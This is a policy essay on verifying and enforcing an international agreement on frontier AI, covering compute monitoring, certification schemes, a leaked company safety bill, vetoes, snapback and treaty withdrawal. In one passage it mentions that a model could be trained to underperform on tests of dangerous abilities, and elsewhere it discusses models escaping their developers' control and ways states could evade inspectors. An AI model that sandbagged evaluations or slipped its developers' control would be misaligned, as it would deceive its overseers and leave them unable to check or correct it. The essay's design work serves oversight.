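The conclusion depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. In a simplified version, suppose the existing balance is worth 1 and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If p is the chance of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worth

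0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − p)

and the state stays in if p is above about 11 percent. If winning is worth three times the existing balance, p has to be above about 56 percent. A government that expects AI to bring lasting supremacy might therefore cheat even if it thought the race was very dangerous.

States would also need to trust the design of an enforcing system far more, because a hidden flaw could free one state from the rules or give it control over its rivals' chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if the processors disagree. They also suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. That would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged devices, which is probably too low for a government whose security depends on it.

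Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the technology was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security. Older chips would need separate monitoring. A government could claim some chips were missing and use them secretly, though an enforcing system could require each chip to have a temporary licence, which would not be renewed if the chip was reported missing.

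### An example: one declared data centre

Suppose a company declares a data centre with 20,000 H100 chips and says that for the next thirty days it will use them only for inference. Inspectors compare the chips with the register, attach power meters and make sure every data cable passes through a fingerprinting device.

At the end of the month, the inspectors choose 3,200 fingerprints at random. The company sends the matching records and the model to a sealed computer that both sides have examined. The computer repeats the work and reports only whether the results match.

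| Information | Inspectors | Host state | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, type and location of chips | See it | Sees it | Sees it |
| Electricity readings | See them | Receives a copy | Receives a copy |
| Customers' requests and the model's answers | See only fingerprints | Learns nothing from the inspection | Keeps the full records |
| Model weights and code | Never see them | Learns nothing from the inspection | Keeps them, and lends a copy to the sealed computer |
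| Result of the repeated work | See match or mismatch | Sees match or mismatch | Sees the result and which records inspectors chose |

If the company had falsified one record in a thousand, inspectors sampling 3,200 records would have a 96 percent chance of choosing at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96). If it had falsified one in ten thousand, the chance would be only 27 percent, and inspectors would need ten times as many samples to get back to 96 percent. A mismatch wouldn't prove cheating either, because AI systems don't always produce exactly the same output twice.

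Secretly diverting even a small share of these chips could be a serious violation. At the speed used in the table of hidden sites, the chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in thirty days, so 2 percent of them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. The fingerprints might reveal someone sending the new model out over the network, but not the training itself. An employee could also carry the weights out on a portable drive, so inspectors would have to control what people take out of the building as well as what leaves over the network.

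A host state would give up less by revealing the location of a data centre this large than Stalin would have by revealing his uranium plants, because satellites can probably see it already. The host would worry more about revealing which buildings did military work. It could keep that work at a separate site and let inspectors count the chips there but not monitor them. Its rivals would then know how much computing power they could not check, and could decide whether to accept that.

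### Work that is hard to classify

The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results, so training uses much of its computing power to produce answers, as inference does. A finished model that writes code for its successor is also doing inference, so a data centre could pass the inspection in the example even if its chips were used only for AI research. To enforce a rule against automated AI research, inspectors would need to know what the company was asking its models to do, which may be the secret it most wants to protect.

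Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a similar limit, since whether a computation is malicious often depends on how someone uses the result. The understanding on military AI that the United States announced after the Shenzhen summit would be even harder to check, because no power meter can show whether a human approved an attack. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

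Sealed computers could run safety tests on a model without revealing its weights, which would make it unnecessary to classify every computation. But a developer might train the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Inspection is therefore better suited to limits on chips and training than to rules about what AI is for.

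### How far have the trials got?

In the July 2026 open letter, employees of frontier developers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). Engineers have begun to build some of the technical tools, but only on a very small scale.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that intercepts data on a single rack of H200 chips and reruns samples of the work. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, develops this equipment, so it has an interest in presenting the field as promising. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more independent trial, in which an outside institute attacks a monitoring system on two servers with sixteen H100 chips in total. Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance, and the results will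 be public even if the system fails. Lucid also offers researchers a test site in Sunnyvale, California, with one equipment cabinet and no guaranteed AI chips.

Cankaya and colleagues want their fingerprinting device to work in data centres with 100,000 chips or more. Nobody has shown that methods tested on one chip or one rack will work at that scale against a government trying to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could get around the technical layers until much more research was done.

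The United States and China would also need to test the equipment together, or at least examine each other's results, before either relied on it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends developing methods that both countries can trust, and says that finding acceptable arrangements will require work with public authorities and industry. Amodo has asked governments and companies which claims they most want to check, because some of the tools can verify only one kind of claim.

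## How could an international body bind private AI companies?

An international body would normally bind AI companies through their governments. A treaty creates duties for the states that ratify it, and each state then passes laws that its companies must obey. Those laws could allow the body to send its own inspectors to company sites. The body could instead check only whether each country regulates its companies properly, and members could refuse to trade with countries that failed.

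A treaty may have no effect inside a country until the legislature passes a law to implement it. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that American police had failed to tell 51 Mexicans, later sentenced to death by state courts, that they could contact their consulate. It ruled that the United States must review their cases. Four years later the US Supreme Court held that the ruling did not bind state courts without a law from Congress, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, in breach of the country's international obligations. If an international AI body ordered an American company to halt a training run, and Congress had not written the body's powers into law, the company could argue that the order did not bind it.

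### Inspectors at company sites

The closest model for direct inspection is the ban on chemical weapons. Applied to AI, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The treaty obliges each member to forbid certain training runs and to admit inspectors.
2. Each member passes a law that makes companies declare their large data centres and sets penalties for lying.
3. Companies report to a national authority, which passes the information to the international body.
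4. Inspectors visit, accompanied by local officials. If a company keeps them out, the host country's courts and police have to get them in.
5. Inspectors report what they find. If a company has broken the rules, its government must stop it, and the body can act only against that government.

The last step is the weakest, because a government that considers a developer vital to national security may prefer to shield it. Governments can also weaken the duty when they draft the treaty, as they did in the Council of Europe's AI convention, which lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. Chemical producers supported inspections partly because they would otherwise have lost exports, and AI developers would probably want a similar incentive as well as protection for their secrets.

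Companies can also look for a friendlier government. The International Seabed Authority signs contracts directly with mining companies, each sponsored by a member state. One of them, the Canadian firm The Metals Company, had exploration rights sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. In 2025 it asked the United States, which is not a member of the Authority, for a mining permit instead.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

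Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would audit each country's laws and regulator against minimum standards and decide whether to certify the country. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to inspect companies or see their models. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

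Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. Sanctions often fail because each government would rather let others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that enforce the trade bans. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would risk losing access to the other members' markets.

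They support the idea with a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties fail to achieve their goals. The main exceptions were trade and finance treaties, which are not quite the same as a safety treaty with a trade penalty. But the study also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to help treaties on other subjects.

World trade law might allow such bans. In 2001 judges at the World Trade Organization accepted an American ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing rules did not protect sea turtles, after rejecting an earlier version as discriminatory. Customs officers would have more trouble enforcing a ban on AI. They could block an online model from an uncertified country, but they could not tell whether an engineer had used one to design an imported car.

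The plan also leaves out AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, because Trager and colleagues expect military agreements to take longer. This exclusion makes an agreement easier to reach, but a developer could move its riskiest work into a military contract.

### Aviation audits and financial blacklists

The certification plan borrows from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well countries oversee their airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but individual governments can impose penalties. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricts airlines from countries that fall short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have similar policies.

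Thailand's experience shows this can work. In 2015 ICAO reported a serious safety concern about how Thailand licensed airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, and the FAA later barred Thai airlines from adding American routes. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017. The FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025, so a country can face restrictions for years after ICAO withdraws its warning.

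African airlines have fared worse under the EU's own list of banned airlines, which includes many of them. The African Airlines Association has complained that the list harms even companies that do not fly to Europe, and that their European competitors benefit most. Passengers need protection from unsafe aircraft, but a government that bans a foreign airline may also be helping its own airlines.

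Audits of regulators can also miss failures in the richest countries. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety review of the 737 MAX, and other countries largely relied on the FAA's approval. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Under a certification scheme for AI, every member would similarly depend on how closely American regulators examined American models.

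Trager and colleagues' other main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about forty members that sets rules against money laundering. It puts countries with weak controls on a "grey list" and the worst on a "black list". Banks then become wary of the listed countries, even where no law requires caution. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6 percent of its GDP on average.

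Such pressure changes laws more easily than behaviour. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that many did not apply them well. An AI certifier might likewise find that countries have good laws but that few have regulators able to test a model.

The FATF's lists have also been easier on powerful countries. None of the fifteen places on its first blacklist, in 2000, was an FATF member, and several were tiny islands such as Nauru and Niue. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms to set up anonymous companies. Firms in tax havens followed the rules on checking customers' identities more often than those in rich countries, and American firms were among the worst. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns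 companies, but did not list it. Congress then passed a disclosure law, and the FATF raised the rating in 2024. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from the law.

Trager and colleagues want a board that represents countries with and without frontier developers. This would give the weaker countries a say, though the penalties would still be unequal. Members would lose almost nothing by refusing AI from Kenya, but they would lose most of the best models by refusing AI from the United States.

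### Reaching developers through their customers

The European Union already binds foreign developers without a treaty, because its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. All such developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP must generally also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

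These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers for only four months, so it is not yet clear whether it will use them against a large American developer, especially since Washington has threatened tariffs over European digital rules.

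OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still subject to the law, but a company that dislikes EU rules can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some models in 2024.

Control over market access gives governments much more power over what a company sells than over what it builds. A developer could train a model, never offer it in Europe, and use it privately to develop a successor. The European Commission would have little power over that work, although it may be the most dangerous kind. A certification scheme could do better, but only if its standards required national regulators to supervise unreleased models.

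### What developers say they want

Leaders of the main developers have often supported international oversight in general terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested in 2025 that a joint research centre could work alongside an inspectorate. In February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI repeated his suggestion of a body like the IAEA. Anthropic says only governments can set rules for the whole industry and negotiate international agreements.

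In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately adopted the proposal for outside evaluators. In *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Gibson (2026) reported that leaders of other large AI companies had joined the call.

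Lifland (2026) objects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei relies too much on a slowdown within the United States. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China will last, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and wants to keep chip export controls while talking to China. A company with that view might accept strict inspectors at home but still oppose the chip sales that could bring China into a treaty.

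Developers want their rivals to face the same rules. In November Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14. If each new model takes 60 days to build with the help of the previous one, a company that waits 14 days can complete almost five rounds a year, while one that waits 90 completes fewer than two and a half. Few companies would accept that disadvantage alone, and an American law would not remove it if Chinese developers could ignore the wait.

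Companies also want one set of rules. OpenAI asked the US government in 2025 for relief from differing state AI laws. An international body could offer similar relief by having every member accept the same safety test, as members of the International Electrotechnical Commission do for electrical equipment. This would save companies money, but a poor test would let a dangerous model into every member's market at once.

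### Anthropic's draft bill

A leaked American bill shows what terms a developer may seek when it drafts legislation. In June 2026 Anthropic called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency able to block dangerous models. The Decoder reported that Dario Amodei, the company's CEO, compared this to the FAA's inspections of aircraft. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress.

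Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

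*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the main complaints in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

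| Subject | Anthropic's draft | Critics' objection | Anthropic's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | A court decides "without deference" to the government or evaluators | The court must consider harm from blocking the model, but not harm from leaving it in use | The power needs protection against abuse, but the bar must not be too high to use |
| Evaluators | They register themselves, need no licence, and developers may pay them | They will compete to offer the easiest audit | States should keep a role in setting standards for them |
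| State laws | Federal law overrides some of them, including those on disclosure and outside evaluation | Only Congress could then strengthen the rules | The wording was "not precise enough" and would change |
| Size of the risk | The same thresholds as in California law | Too high | It is probably time to review them |

Hashim acknowledged that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research. But under its terms, the government would have to prove that a disaster was imminent, and it would depend on evaluators the developer had chosen for the evidence. That proof could come too late. The AI Security Institute's directors have given a similar warning about evidence of a sharp acceleration.

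Anthropic had some reason to want a court involved. According to Mowshowitz, the US government had already forced the model Claude Fable 5 out of use without any formal procedure, which damaged relations with allies. He wants a legal power to take a model down immediately, with a quick court challenge afterward. This would address much of Anthropic's concern about abuse without leaving a dangerous model running while the court decides. Companies would probably want a similar right to appeal an international body's orders, which would require judges who could rule within days.

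Amodei later went further than Cimino. In a 7 December post reported by 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he admitted that the draft should not have looked like a complete bill and that its limits on state laws were too broad. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation. He now says federal law should mainly be a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying companies should remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. The bills Anthropic supports in the coming months will be better evidence of its position than the draft or the apology.

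### Should companies have seats or votes?

*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) would make companies members of a global AI organisation, alongside states, researchers and civil society groups. Bayer argues that large technology companies already heavily influence governments, and that a formal role would bring their lobbying into the open. States could veto the basic ethical standards. Companies that let other software connect to powerful models would sign contracts with the organisation, and could lose the right to offer those connections if they broke its standards. Her precedent is ICANN, which manages the internet's address system largely through private contracts. Like the EU's law, the scheme would do little about models that a company used only internally.

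The International Labour Organization has given employers votes since 1919. Each country sends two delegates from government, one from employers and one from workers. A new labour treaty needs a two-thirds majority, so employers cannot block it alone. They have more power where members decide by consensus. In 2012, the organisation's main supervisory committee examined no individual countries' violations because of a dispute between employers and workers over the right to strike.

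Giving AI companies votes would be riskier, because few companies lead the field. Three or four developers could fill all the industry seats and shape rules to suit themselves, for example by requiring audits that a smaller competitor could not afford. An oversight body needs their technical knowledge, but it can get this by letting them comment on draft rules and sit on advisory committees.

Denying companies a vote would not prevent regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it regulates. Only states vote at the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency that Trager and colleagues also use as a model. Yet the research group InfluenceMap found that 31 percent of the national delegations at a 2017 environmental meeting included business representatives. Expertise is hard to separate from commercial interest in AI too, and two of the twelve people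 who wrote the certification plan worked for Microsoft.

Evaluators who work inside a company may also grow too close to it. Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for such evaluators, but a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with the developer would reduce this risk.

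How evaluators are chosen and paid may matter even more. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. An AI body could collect a fee from every developer and assign the evaluators itself, though qualified evaluators are so scarce that it would have trouble finding ones who had never worked for a developer.

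## Who should be able to block decisions, and when may a member leave?

Powerful states could probably accept an AI treaty that gives them no veto over inspections or findings of breach, but they will want one over new duties and the heaviest penalties. How hard they insist will probably depend on how easily they can leave, because a veto and a right to withdraw both protect a state from being bound against its will. A state that can leave in four months has less need for a veto than one that must stay for twenty years.

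Letting members leave quickly also gives some of them an informal veto. If the United States or China threatened to leave over a new rule, the other members would probably drop it, because the treaty would achieve little without that country. The same threat from a smaller member, such as Portugal, might not stop the rule from passing.

### What should a veto cover?

A veto is easiest to justify for rule changes, because a state that ratified one set of duties did not agree to whatever a majority might prefer later. Aarne and Petrie, who studied how states could jointly update rules built into AI chips, give the example of a majority that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country. They expect major states to demand a veto for this reason, and suggest that smaller states could share one as a bloc.

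The drawback is that the rules can then be only as cautious as the most risk-tolerant veto holder wants. That state can also loosen the rules just by blocking every change, because a fixed threshold allows more capable models as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP that stays unchanged for two years will let through models that would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. The treaty could instead lower the threshold on a fixed yearly schedule unless members voted to stop, so that the state would need other members' votes to loosen the rules. But nobody knows how fast training methods will improve, so the schedule might turn out to be much too strict or too lax.

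A veto over inspections would help stop rivals from using them to spy or to disrupt a competitor's work, but other protections can deal with much of this risk. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would allow at most twenty challenge inspections a year in any one country, and both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors. With those limits in place, there seems to be little reason to let the United States and China also block inspections of their own sites, as the draft does. Both accepted the chemical weapons treaty without such a veto. A veto would also be most useful to a state with something to hide, and a few weeks' delay might be long enough to finish a forbidden training run.

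A veto over findings of breach would protect a state from a hostile majority that declared it guilty on thin evidence, perhaps as a pretext for sanctions. But it would also let a state block a finding against itself, and a finding alone does not force anyone to act. The IAEA's Board can find a state in breach by a simple majority, and the great powers have stayed in the agency. An AI body could require two-thirds of its members to agree and publish the inspectors' technical report separately, so that governments could read the evidence even if the vote failed.

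Penalties are the hardest case. A penalty heavy enough to deter a great power may also provoke it to leave or retaliate, so there is good reason to let the great powers block the most dangerous penalties. But if they could block all penalties, they would in effect be exempt from the treaty. One compromise is to list moderate penalties in the treaty, such as a suspension of chip sales, and apply them without a vote, while letting the great powers veto anything harsher. The listed penalties would need to take effect quickly. They can deter a secret training run, but once the run is over, the developer has the model and may already have used it to build a better one.

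### Adopted unless everyone objects

Some agreements keep the veto but let a decision stand when members disagree. The best-known example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a ruling stands unless every member rejects it, a rule called reverse consensus. The country that won can therefore keep the ruling in force alone by refusing to reject it. The same rule applies when a government asks for judges to hear its complaint, and when it asks permission to retaliate against a country that has ignored a ruling.

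However, any single member can still block the appointment of judges to the WTO's Appellate Body. American governments had complained for years that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their 90-day deadline. From 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment to the seven-seat body. In December 2019 the number of judges fell to one, too few to hear appeals, which need three judges each.

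Losing countries have since been able to stall rulings by appealing to an empty court. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after the European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. The EU, China and others have set up a substitute process for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

Reverse consensus therefore protected each ruling but not the court that made it. An AI treaty that let inspections go ahead by default would have the same weakness if one member could block the budget or the appointment of the chief inspector. The treaty could let officials stay in office until members agree on successors, and carry over last year's budget until they agree on a new one.

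### Sanctions that return by themselves

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a stronger device, usually called snapback. The Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, but any participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

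The rule left room for argument about who could start the process. The United States tried to start it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and thirteen of the Council's fifteen members said it no longer had the right to do so.

Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, made a second attempt in August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed to extend the deal's framework by six months and lost by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

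Russia and China rejected this. Their main legal argument was that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and so could not invoke it. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification from a participant. RFE/RL (2025) reported that a Russian envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, denied that snapback had happened or ever would. Russia and China later added that the resolution behind the deal had expired in October 2025, so the Council no longer had any role in Iran's nuclear programme.

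Russia and China could not stop UN sanctions on Iran from returning, but they obstructed the bodies meant to monitor them. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* describes a meeting in June 2026 at which the two tried to prevent any discussion of the sanctions committee's work. They lost the vote, which was procedural and so not subject to veto. In September the committee still had no chair or expert panel, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which ended the Council's authority to fill the panel's empty posts.

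Before the sanctions returned, Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran expert at an American think tank, told RFE/RL that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the expert panel. They have not recreated it, so snapback has failed by that test. It did give governments a legal basis for enforcing the sanctions, which they could not have got from an ordinary vote. But national governments have to carry out UN sanctions, and two of the most powerful say these sanctions do not exist.

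This problem would be worse for an AI agreement if the accused state were a great power. It would help to name in advance who can start the process and who certifies that it is complete, and to restore only measures that the accuser controls. For example, if the United States had relaxed its chip export controls in return for Chinese limits on training, it could restore the controls with the cooperation of only the few other countries in the supply chain.

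### Powers that expire

An expiry date also means that those who want a measure to continue must win a new vote. The MIRI draft uses one to make emergency powers less alarming. If the director tightens a rule alone, the tightened rule lapses after thirty days unless both founders approve it. A state that would reject a permanent change might accept one that lasts a month. But thirty days may be too short to investigate the danger, and either founder could end the emergency rule by doing nothing.

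Whether expiry makes AI development safer depends on what expires. A state that dislikes inspection benefits when the inspectors' mandate expires, but a state that wants to keep running a large data centre has to satisfy the others when its permission runs out. The expiring chip rules that Aarne and Petrie propose would work like the data centre permission.

If a majority can extend the old rules, no single state can extract concessions from the others by refusing to agree. But if three blocs held the keys, any two could still threaten the third. Aarne and Petrie also point out that if too few signatures were needed, a state could cheat by agreeing to stricter rules for everyone while secretly extending the old ones for its own chips.

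### One suspected training run under three rules

Suppose States A and B founded an AI body that bans training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. A whistleblower and satellite images suggest that A has put 20,000 H100 chips in an undeclared building. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, the chips would need about two months to reach the limit.

Under an ordinary veto, A can block an inspection that B requests from the council. B can then publish its evidence, but this may expose the whistleblower, and A can dismiss the evidence as forged. The MIRI draft would at least require A to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, but it would not require A to admit inspectors.

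If inspections go ahead unless members block them, as under the chemical weapons treaty, A has twelve hours to find enough allies to stop the inspection, which a founder may struggle to do. On that treaty's timetable, inspectors could be inside about a week after B's request. By then A could delete files and carry away a copy of the model, but it could hardly move 20,000 chips unnoticed. A could also lock the gate, which would break the treaty but still keep the inspectors out.

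Under an automatic-return rule, B notifies the council of its accusation against A, and the restrictions that B lifted when the treaty began return after thirty days unless the council votes to keep them lifted. B can veto that vote. American chip controls would return if A were China, and China could restore limits on rare earths if A were the United States. After thirty days, A's training run could be half finished. The restrictions would also return if the accusation were false.

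| Rule | Who must act? | What happens if members deadlock? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary veto | B must win A's consent | No inspection | A can protect itself even when guilty |
| Unless blocked | A must find votes against the inspection | Inspectors go in | A can refuse entry |
| Automatic return | A's supporters must win a vote that B can veto | Old restrictions return | B can abuse it, and A may finish first |

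Combining the last two rules would remove some of these weaknesses. Inspectors would go in unless a large majority objected, and if A kept them out, the restrictions would return within days. The chief inspector, rather than B, would certify that A had refused entry. A refusal is much easier to establish than what a computer was calculating, so it would be harder for B to invent a breach or for A to deny one. A might still refuse entry if it decided that the model was worth the penalty.

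### How do treaties end?

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member generally has no right to leave a treaty that does not mention withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Most arms control treaties, however, include a withdrawal clause.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed how weapons and environmental treaties end. The treaties set dates, notice periods and reasons for leaving, but none set conditions for ending the treaty altogether once it had served its purpose. These examples come from the survey.

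| Treaty | How long does it last? | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years, after which it ends for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | No limit | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | No limit | One year, after four years as a member | Nobody has left |
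| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus up to five more | Three months | Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No limit | One year, after the first three years | The United States has left twice |

A missing end condition matters more for a limit on AI than for a ban on germ weapons, which hardly anyone wants to lift. An AI limit that made sense this year could block useful and safe systems later. Governments may hesitate to accept a limit if they cannot see how it would end.

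Finke proposes a five-year limit on training computation, during which a new organisation would write conditions for raising the limit. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The members would have to agree to the conditions, and could then raise the limit in steps as developers and governments met them. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end.

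It is sensible to leave the conditions until later, because nobody can yet write good ones. Finke considers one possible condition, a test in which people try to make a model produce harmful answers. In one test, participants spent about 3,000 hours on a protected model, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that had relied on the earlier result would have raised its limit too soon. Counting accidents is no safer, since a state that wanted to keep the limit could cause some, and a year without accidents among weaker models is little evidence about stronger ones.

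The five-year deadline is riskier. If an extension needs everyone's agreement, a state that wants the limit to end can refuse both the conditions and the extension. Developers who expect the treaty to lapse can also spend the fifth year preparing for a race. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members approve the conditions, which would weaken a single holdout. The treaty could instead keep the existing limit in force until members agree on conditions, but a state that wanted AI development to resume might never sign a treaty that its rivals could prolong forever.

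### Why four months' notice?

Finke would let a member leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined, but that some state outside the treaty could still become a serious competitor. That state might obtain enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre for them. The members would then need to be free of the limit before it could overtake them.

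According to the figures Finke cites, developers have completed a frontier data centre in as little as about four months, while the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt data centre is twelve months. To be safe, he bases the notice period for leaving on the shorter time. A member that gives notice when a newcomer starts construction will then be free to exceed the limit by the time the newcomer's data centre is ready. Four months is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

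The calculation gives the longest notice period that a worried member could accept, assuming the member learns of the project immediately. If it learned two months late, it would remain bound for two months after construction finished. Faster construction would also require a shorter notice period.

The members who stay, by contrast, want time to respond before the departing state starts training. If that state kept 100,000 H100 chips, it could prepare the data and code during its four months' notice and complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP within twelve days of leaving. A short notice period therefore protects members well against an outsider but gives them little protection against a member that leaves.

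The MIRI draft puts more weight on the danger from a departing member. The agreement would last indefinitely, and a state would have to give twelve months' notice before leaving. During that year, it would have to hand its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines to the council or make them permanently unusable. Even after leaving, it could face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

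A small country might accept those terms in return for access to chips. It is hard to imagine the United States agreeing to destroy most of its AI industry as a condition of leaving, or complying if it had agreed. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. These would make leaving much harder, but each government would have to trust its rival never to use the switch in an unrelated crisis.

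A more acceptable rule might make a departing state give up only what it gained by joining. It would keep the chips it brought into the agreement but lose any it bought later, along with shared research and access to other members' models. A state that had benefited a great deal would lose a lot by leaving, but the rule would not stop a state that already had all the chips it needed.

Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the 1922 naval treaty, which allowed no early exit, and to the quarrels over later withdrawals. Dropping the clause seems a mistake for a treaty between great powers. A government with no lawful way out may break the rules in secret, whereas a notice period gives the other members a warning. Finke himself notes that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves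 them too little freedom.

### What can members do about a breach?

The mildest responses are extra inspections and the loss of voting rights, followed by the loss of whatever the treaty provides, such as chips, models or money. These measures are fairly easy to apply because members only have to stop giving something. They would hurt a country that depends on imported chips much more than they would hurt the United States.

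Members could also stop complying themselves. International law generally lets a state suspend its duties towards a treaty partner that has committed a serious breach, and the state doesn't need a council's permission. This may be the strongest deterrent between two equal rivals, since neither can expect to race alone for long. But suspending compliance would restart the race that the treaty was meant to prevent, so governments might overlook small violations, and a cheat could exploit that.

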